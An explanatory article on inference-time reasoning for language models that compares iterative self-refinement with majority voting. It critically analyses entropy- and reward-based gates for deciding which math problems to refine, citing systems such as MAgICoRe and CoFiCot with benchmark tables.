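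In one example, the model had to identify the curve (x/2 − 3)² + y² = 10, which is an ellipse. A plain vote over 61 samples chose "circle" by 34 votes to 27. One of the solutions in the adaptive method also began with "circle" and kept that answer through two revisions. The third revision changed it to "ellipse" and the fourth left the solution unchanged, so the method kept its vote and moved on to a new sample. The final vote was 13 to 5 for "ellipse". A solution that stops changing can also be wrong, because the rule checks only whether revision still has an effect.

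This study counted all the compute, including the prompts and any discarded work. At the largest budget, the adaptive method and plain voting were about equally accurate on MATH500, AMC and AIME 2024. Plain voting was up to 7.3 points better on AIME 2025 and OlympiadBench, a set of harder competition problems. On MATH500 both reached 84.6% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the plain vote used about 97 samples per problem and the adaptive method used about 16 solutions plus their revisions. The refined vote in *Refining Over Resampling* had scored 81.6% with the same model. The two set-ups differ in other ways, but a larger plain vote could probably have produced much of the gain that appeared to come from refinement in that paper.

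Most of the adaptive method's improvement also came from new samples. Revising the first four solutions added at most 2.5 points, while replacing finished solutions with new ones added 3.0 to 6.0. The method's main advantage was speed. On part of MATH500, its median time per question was 78.5 seconds, compared with 176.5 for plain voting at the same accuracy, because the software can check the unchanged opening of a revision in parallel instead of generating it word by word. However, plain voting used less than half as much total compute to reach that accuracy.

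The way the model revised mattered a great deal. These are the numbers of answers that four methods repaired and spoiled on MATH500:

| Method | Repaired | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive method | 663 | 357 |
| Four fixed rounds of the same revision | 173 | 96 |
| Separate critique, then correction | 244 | 258 |
| Revision by random sampling, repeated | 218 | 278 |

The last method sampled each revision at random and kept revising until the budget ran out. Its accuracy fell from 79.3% to 59.0% as the budget grew. The separate critique had helped in the earlier study, but here it spoiled slightly more answers than it corrected.

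Whether revision beat plain voting depended largely on net repair, which is repairs minus losses, divided by the number of revisions. This directly measures the quantity in the break-even formula. Across models and problem sets, net repair correlated at 0.76 with the adaptive method's lead over plain voting. Where net repair was above 0.25%, the adaptive method was 1.3 points better on average. Where net repair was negative, plain voting was 8.7 points better, and the gap reached 20.4 points on LiveBench, a set of logic and spatial puzzles.

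Even a positive net repair can be misleading. In two tests with Gemma 4, the adaptive method led by 7.0 and 14.5 points mainly because only about 40% of the first solutions gave their answer in the required format, while nearly all the revised ones did. A clearer first prompt or a more tolerant parser might have produced the same gain without revision.

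## Does refining only the high-entropy problems work?

Refining only the high-entropy problems can work better than refining all of them, but entropy alone has contributed little. MAgICoRe (2024) and CoFiCot (2026), the two systems with the most detailed tests, got their best results by combining entropy with other signals, including reward-model scores. Tests on newer models suggest that refining only selected problems often saves compute without making the answers more accurate.

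### How MAgICoRe chooses what to refine

MAgICoRe, by Chen and colleagues, makes its decision in five steps:

1. The model samples forty solutions at a temperature of 0.8.
2. An outcome reward model and a process reward model each give every solution a score.
3. The entropy check computes H, the answer entropy weighted by those scores. It converts H into a confidence C = σ(2(1 − H)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), and passes if C is at least 0.5.
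4. The quality check passes if the solutions behind the most common answer score at least as well, on average, as all forty.
5. If either check passes, the system takes a reward-weighted vote. It refines the solutions only if both checks fail.

The system runs both checks with each reward model, and a check passes only if it passes with both.

In each round of refinement, the model receives a solution with a score out of ten for each step, explains what is wrong with the steps that score below six, and rewrites the solution using that explanation. After rewriting all forty solutions, the system has eighty, and it keeps the forty that the outcome reward model scores highest. It then repeats the two checks and stops if either passes, or after three rounds.

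The confidence formula is simpler than it looks. σ(x) is at least 0.5 exactly when x is at least 0, so the entropy check passes whenever H is at most 1. The multiplier of 2 has no effect on the decision. With natural logarithms, the check treats these splits of the total score as follows:

| Split | H | C | Entropy check |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer only | 0 | 0.88 | passes |
| 50/50 | 0.69 | 0.65 | passes |
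| 60/30/10 | 0.90 | 0.55 | passes |
| Three equal shares | 1.10 | 0.45 | fails |
| 50% and five shares of 10% | 1.50 | 0.27 | fails |

The 0.5 threshold depends on the base of the logarithm, though Chen and colleagues present it as natural and needing no tuning. With base 2, H is 1 for an even two-way split, so the 60/30/10 split would fail.

The cut-off can also pass a tied vote and fail one with a clear winner. If forty equally scored solutions split 20–20 between two answers, the entropy check passes. If 27 agree and the other 13 each give a different answer, H is 1.46 and the check fails. The quality check can correct the second case by keeping a well-scored majority answer out of refinement, but it can't correct the first, because refinement requires both checks to fail. For the same reason, MAgICoRe never refines a unanimous answer, however low its reward scores are, so it has no protection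 against self-consistent errors.

### How much the gate contributed

Chen and colleagues tested the parts separately with Llama-3-8B, using one round of refinement, on 500 MATH problems and the 974 mathematics questions in MMLU:

| Method | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Plain vote, 120 samples | 63.0% | 40.6% |
| Reward-weighted vote, no refinement | 64.7% | 44.0% |
| Refine every problem | 60.9% | 38.8% |
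| Refine if the quality check fails | 66.4% | 43.6% |
| Refine if the entropy check fails | 66.1% | 44.2% |
| Refine if both checks fail | 67.3% | 46.0% |

Refining every problem made results much worse than no refinement, while using the full gate made them better. But with the entropy check alone, the model solved only one more MATH problem than with no refinement, and about fourteen more MMLU problems.

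Another gate, which asked Llama-3-8B how confident it was, gives a rough idea of the noise. The model was confident about every problem in the comparison with MATH's difficulty levels, so this gate should have refined nothing and matched the vote without refinement. It did so on MMLU, but on MATH it scored 44.4%, two problems higher than the vote. A difference of two problems is therefore just noise, unless the model was unsure about some of the level 3 problems, which that comparison left out. Asking the model to label each problem easy or hard scored 45.0% on MATH, better than either check alone, but only 65.2% on MMLU.

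The full gate raised the number of correct answers on MATH by ten. If refinement fixed twenty answers and spoiled ten, a difference at least that large in either direction would occur by chance about 10% of the time. The gain of about 25 questions on MMLU makes a real benefit more likely.

The second check helps by reducing refinement. The full gate refines only problems that fail both checks, while the entropy-only gate also refines problems where the answers are scattered but the most common one scores well. Refining these extra problems reduced the number of correct answers by about nine on MATH and twelve on MMLU.

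Much of MAgICoRe's advantage over plain voting comes from weighting the votes by reward scores, which does not depend on the gate. On MATH, MAgICoRe led the 120-sample vote by 5.4 points after one round of refinement, and weighting accounted for 3.4 of those points. On MMLU, it accounted for 1.7 of the 4.3 points. Two more rounds raised the scores to 47.8% on MATH and 68.9% on MMLU, and further rounds added almost nothing.

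Some of the remaining gain may come from having more solutions to choose from. When Chen and colleagues replaced the step scores in the reviews with random numbers, accuracy on MMLU was still 66.4%, which kept about two thirds of the gain from gated refinement. On MATH, accuracy fell to 43.8%, slightly below the accuracy without refinement. A useful control would have been to draw forty new solutions on each hard problem, keep the best forty of the eighty, and take the same weighted vote, but the published ablations don't include this.

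### CoFiCot's three signals

CoFiCot, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Queries Need Deep Thought*, built on similar ideas, rates each problem easy, medium or hard on three signals:

| Signal | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence C, from the same entropy formula | above 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.3 or less |
| Quality of the most common answer, in standard deviations above the average score | 0.5 or more | 0 to 0.5 | below 0 |
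| Number of steps the model expects to need | lowest third | middle third | highest third |

The limits on C correspond to entropies of about 0.80 and 1.42, so an even split between two answers is rated easy, an even split among three or four is medium, and an even split among five is hard. CoFiCot scores the ratings 1, 2 and 3 and averages them. Easy problems go to a reward-weighted vote, and all others go to refinement.

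CoFiCot averages three ratings, so it may still refine a unanimous answer. Such an answer is rated 1 for entropy, and it is rated 2 for quality because its average reward score is also the overall average. If the expected solution is long, the third rating is 3 and the average is 2, which presumably counts as medium. Low reward scores would not change any of the three ratings, so whether the answer is refined depends on the expected length.

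CoFiCot's repairs are also narrower. The process reward model finds the first step that scores below 0.5. The language model keeps everything before that step, rewrites the step, and regenerates the rest of the solution. In one example, the task is to count the ways to arrange the letters of APPLE. Many solutions give 120, the number of arrangements of five different letters. The reward model gives a low score to the third step, where the solution applies that formula. The rewritten step accounts for the repeated P, and the new ending divides 120 by 2 to get 60.

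After each round, the system keeps the best forty solutions and rates the problem again. It stops if the new rating is easy, and otherwise continues for up to two rounds on medium problems or three on hard ones.

These are Zhang and colleagues' results with Llama-3-8B:

| Version | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| No refinement | 89.1% | 41.2% |
| Refine every problem | 88.5% | 45.1% |
| Gate using entropy only | 86.8% | 43.4% |
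| Gate using expected steps only | 87.2% | 44.6% |
| Gate using entropy and expected steps | 89.3% | 46.2% |
| Gate using quality and expected steps | 89.7% | 45.9% |
| Gate using all three signals | 91.8% | 47.9% |

Refining every problem with CoFiCot lowered accuracy slightly on the easier set but raised it by 3.9 points on MATH. The same policy lowered MAgICoRe's accuracy on MATH by 5.2 points, although both systems used the same solver, the same two reward models and forty initial solutions. CoFiCot's repairs may do less harm because they keep the steps before the first error. CoFiCot could also use up to three rounds of refinement, while MAgICoRe's ablation used one.

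CoFiCot's larger gain from refinement is due in large part to its weaker baseline. Without refinement, CoFiCot scored 41.2% on MATH and MAgICoRe scored 44.0%, although both took a reward-weighted vote over forty solutions. The complete systems scored almost the same, at 47.9% for CoFiCot and 47.8% for MAgICoRe after three rounds.

### Whether the gates picked the right problems

Comparing a gated system with both extremes shows how well the gate chose. Its score minus the score without refinement gives the effect of refining the problems it selected. The score for refining everything minus its score gives the effect that refinement would have had on the problems it skipped. A gate that improves accuracy over both extremes has a positive first number and a negative second one. These are the differences in percentage points:

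| System, gate and problem set | Effect on selected problems | Effect on skipped problems |
|---|---|---|
| MAgICoRe, both checks, MMLU | +2.6 | −6.4 |
| MAgICoRe, both checks, MATH | +2.0 | −7.2 |
| MAgICoRe, entropy only, MMLU | +1.4 | −5.2 |
| MAgICoRe, entropy only, MATH | +0.2 | −5.4 |
| CoFiCot, all signals, GSM8K | +2.7 | −3.3 |
| CoFiCot, all signals, MATH | +6.7 | −2.8 |
| CoFiCot, entropy only, GSM8K | −2.3 | +1.7 |
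| CoFiCot, entropy only, MATH | +2.2 | +1.7 |

The full gates selected problems well in every test. In MAgICoRe, the entropy check was good at identifying problems that should not be refined, but refining the ones it did select helped little on MATH.

On GSM8K, CoFiCot's entropy gate did worse than refining every problem or refining none. Taken literally, this would mean that the gate refined the problems where refinement did harm and skipped the ones where it would have helped. That is hard to believe, because entropy usually tracks errors. CoFiCot also uses entropy to set the number of rounds and decide when to exit, so its gated and ungated versions differ in more than which problems they refine. Random variation between runs may also contribute. Still, these results don't support using entropy by itself.

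Entropy may be a weak guide to refinement because it doesn't show whether any of the sampled answers is correct. *Learning to Refine: Self-Refinement of Parallel Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) tested a model trained to read four candidate solutions and write a better one. When exactly one of the four was correct, the model reached 60.2% accuracy, compared with 18.8% for a majority vote. When none was correct, its accuracy was 5.9%. Four different answers have the same entropy whether one is right or all are wrong, so a rule that refines high-entropy problems would select both kinds.

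*Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) similarly found that refinement helped small reasoning models mainly when they were uncertain, and mostly by completing solutions they could already reach. Entropy measured on tokens has the same limit. *Think Just Enough* (2025) notes that its entropy signal can show when to stop but not whether a wrong first step can still lead to a correct solution. It also found no threshold that worked across models and problem sets.

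### Reward models and the cost of deciding

Both systems depend heavily on their reward models. When Zhang and colleagues replaced CoFiCot's process reward model with a stronger one, Qwen-Math 7B, accuracy on MATH rose from 48.3% to 54.9%. This gain of 6.6 points is almost as large as the whole benefit of refinement. (The 48.3% comes from the same combination of models that scored 47.9% in the main results, which again suggests that differences of half a point mean little.)

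It isn't obvious why a weaker model should solve the problems when a reward model this strong is available. In the same study, Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 78.8% on MATH with a single attempt, far above the 54.9% that Llama-3-8B reached with forty samples, refinement and the stronger reward model. Refinement still helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH, where CoFiCot scored 91.7%, compared with 86.8% for a plain vote over 120 samples. On GSM8K, the two methods were about level, at 97.2% and 97.3%. Without an ablation for this solver, it's unclear how much of the MATH gain came from the gate and how much from reward-weighted voting.

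Deciding which problems to refine also takes a lot of compute, because both systems first sample and score forty solutions per problem. Zhang and colleagues estimate that 40–60% of problems then skip refinement, but those problems have already used far more compute than an adaptive vote would need. With GPT-4 on GSM8K, voting with early stopping averaged eight samples per problem.

MAgICoRe's reported average of 55 samples per problem also understates the computation it uses. Forty of those samples are initial solutions and an average of 15 are refinements, so about three problems in eight must be refined. Each refined solution needs a review as well as a rewrite, which brings the average to about 70 generated texts per problem, not counting the computation used by the two reward models. That is still fewer than the 120 samples in the plain vote.

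A gate could begin with far fewer samples. Zhang and colleagues suggest starting with about five and drawing the rest only if confidence is low. *When to Vote, When to Rewrite* (2026) starts with two. If the two answers match, the method returns that answer. If they differ, it draws another pair, and if that pair matches, its answer wins the vote. If neither pair matches, the model rewrites the problem statement and solves the new version. Under the 60/30/10 model used earlier, about 29% of problems would reach the rewriting stage, and the method would draw an average of about three samples per problem before any rewriting. With so few samples, answers are more likely to agree by chance.

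### Training a gate

Instead of using a fixed entropy rule, a system can train a gate on examples of when refinement helped. *The ART of LLM Refinement* (2023) describes an early example, a trainable pipeline that first generates questions about the draft to decide whether it needs refinement. After any refinement, another step chooses between the draft and the revision. This step can keep a correct draft when the revision makes it wrong, but it doesn't save the compute used to produce the revision.

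*CoRefine* (2026) trains a small controller to choose between accepting the answer, re-examining the reasoning and trying a different approach. The controller learns to predict which action is most likely to lead to a correct answer, rather than whether the current answer is correct. This is more useful for a gate, because revising a wrong answer is a poor use of compute if revision can't fix it.

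The broadest test of trained gates is Zhang's study, which includes several reasoning models from 2025. Zhang compared each gate with two fixed policies, keeping every first answer and revising every answer. The gates beat both policies in 19 of 25 tests on BoolQ, but in only 5 of 28 on GSM8K and 5 of 25 on Corr2Cause. Gates based on confidence alone beat both in 10 of 17 tests on BoolQ, 4 of 14 on GSM8K and 1 of 15 on Corr2Cause.

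Results for four reasoning models show why the tasks differ:

| Model and task | Keep every answer | Gate | Revise every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning, BoolQ | 84.1% | 85.9% | 74.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b, BoolQ | 82.5% | 85.1% | 84.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 85.9% | 86.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6% | 71.3% | 77.8% |

Revision often does harm on BoolQ, so a gate that allows only high-entropy answers to be revised can prevent some of that harm. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on Corr2Cause, revision helped so often that the gate lost more than half the gain because it left wrong answers unrevised. Even on BoolQ, the median gain over keeping every original answer was only 0.5 points, and Zhang treats all the gate results as exploratory.

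These gates also need examples with known answers, which a developer can first use to measure whether revising every answer helps. A gate is worth training if revision corrects many wrong answers but also spoils many right ones, or if skipping some revisions would save enough compute.

### Gates on newer models

Two 2026 studies compared gated refinement with refining everything on more capable models. In both, the two policies were almost equally accurate.

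Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Inference*, tested DeepSeek-V3.2 on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. The gate used the probabilities the model gave to the answer letters, so it needed only one sample. If the probabilities were too evenly spread, the model was shown its first answer and told to discard it and solve the problem from scratch. The gate selected 61% of the questions, and accuracy rose from 60.72% to 84.03%. Asking again on every question, without the gate, gave 84.35%.

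On the selected questions, the second attempt repaired 2,912 wrong answers (69%) and spoiled 107 correct ones (3.4%). At those rates, revision raises accuracy when initial accuracy is below about 95%. The questions that the gate skipped started at 89%, so revising them helped slightly too. The gate avoided 39% of the second attempts and lowered accuracy by 0.3 points compared with revising every answer.

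The improvement is probably large more because the first attempt scored so poorly than because refinement works well. The model's first answers were right on 14% of history questions and 16% of law questions, little better than random guessing among ten options. After the second attempt, it scored 75% and 66%. Faulty formatting or answer extraction is a more likely cause of such low first scores than ignorance or poor reasoning. In subjects where the first attempt scored above 75%, the gains ranged from 0.1 to 11.7 points.

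Sun's entropy values are also suspect. For correct answers, the average entropy matches the average −log p of the chosen option to six decimal places. If the model always chose its most likely option, this can happen only if the probability was spread exactly evenly over one or more options on each of those questions. Real models rarely produce such even probabilities, so the program may have read them incorrectly. Such an error would also explain why sixteen pairs of thresholds produced only three different selection rates.

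Gains were smaller for three other models on the same questions. Accuracy rose from 76.0% to 78.7% for the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2, from 76.4% to 77.3% for Qwen3-30B and from 81.4% to 82.6% for Qwen3-235B. The gate selected only 21% of the questions for the DeepSeek model. Sun doesn't report results for revising every answer with these models, so we can't tell what the gate contributed to the gains.

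Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, tested four open reasoning models on six sets of mathematics problems. Their gate rates individual solutions rather than problems. It is a tiny neural network that takes the output of a small language model as input, and they trained it on 2,874 solutions marked right or wrong. If the gate rates a solution as probably wrong, the system cuts it off at a paragraph break chosen by a second small network, adds a new user message, "Resolve this concisely", and has the model continue from there.

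| Solutions corrected | Share corrected | Average accuracy of a solution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 37.3% |
| Those the gate rated as probably wrong | 79% | 55.3% |
| All | 100% | 55.2% |
| Exactly the wrong ones, using the answer key | not given | 55.9% |

The gate detected wrong answers very well, with an average AUROC of 0.962, but it improved accuracy by only 0.1 points over correcting every answer. Even a perfect gate would have added only 0.7 points, because gating helps little when correction rarely makes a right answer wrong.

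The gate was more useful for choosing an answer. Among 32 uncorrected solutions per problem, a randomly chosen one was right 37.1% of the time, while the one with the highest gate score was right 52.0% of the time. At least one of the 32 was right for 53.5% of problems, so the highest-scoring solution was nearly always right when any of them was.

Most of the improvement from correction was probably due to a tight length limit. Each solution could use 8,192 tokens, and Qwen3-4B's solutions to AIME 2024 problems averaged about 7,700, so many must have hit the limit. Telling the model to solve the problem concisely helps it reach an answer within the limit. When the limit was tripled, 32 ordinary solutions matched or slightly beat the corrected ones for both Qwen3 models, while DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B still scored 7 points higher with correction. These results are better evidence for cutting short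 overlong solutions than for revising finished ones.

A gate can also direct hard problems to a different kind of sampling. Giannone and colleagues use token entropy near the end of 32 solutions to separate easy problems from hard ones. For easy problems, they return the solution with the lowest entropy. For hard ones, the model builds several solutions in parallel, and the system periodically copies those with low recent entropy and drops others. This raised the accuracy of a single solution by an average of 6.1 points on hard mathematics problems, without a reward model. The method intervenes before a solution is complete, so it doesn't risk spoiling a finished answer.

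### Testing again after refinement

MAgICoRe and CoFiCot decide when to stop refining with the same kind of test they use to decide when to start. But agreement is weaker evidence after refinement, partly because the systems select which solutions to keep. Suppose that, after one round, forty of the eighty solutions give answer A, twenty give B and twenty give C. With equal scores, the entropy is 1.04 and MAgICoRe's entropy check fails. If the outcome reward model scores every solution ending in A slightly higher than the others, the system keeps only those forty. The entropy drops to zero and the check passes, although no solution has changed its answer. A reward model that gave a wrong answer the highest scores would produce the same agreement.

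Revision itself can also create agreement. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) studied panels of models that judge a candidate, see one another's verdicts and arguments, and then vote again. Before the discussion, only 25% of candidates received a unanimous verdict. A single round removed most of the disagreement, mainly because the models reconsidered the candidate and saw the other verdicts. Seeing the full arguments added only 4.3 points. MAgICoRe revises each solution separately, so only the effect of reconsidering could apply there.

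In medical question answering, *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (2026) found that models agreed more after consulting one another, but their agreement became a worse guide to which answers a system should hold back. A model's stated or computed confidence can also rise without becoming more reliable. *Confidence-guided Refinement Reasoning for Zero-shot Question Answering* (2025) keeps the model's first answer if confidence is high, and otherwise has the model answer smaller questions before trying again. These questions tended to raise the model's confidence even when it answered them wrongly, so choosing the more confident of the two final answers brought little improvement.

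Refinement doesn't always make entropy less informative. In *Think Just Enough*, gpt-oss-20b refined its answers to GPQA questions ten times, and average token entropy stayed lower for correct answers than for wrong ones throughout (0.80 against 1.07 overall). That study measured uncertainty within each solution, and selection and shared verdicts do not directly affect that kind of uncertainty. For a system that relies on agreement between answers, a safer stopping rule would compare the refined answers with a few new samples generated without access to the earlier work.
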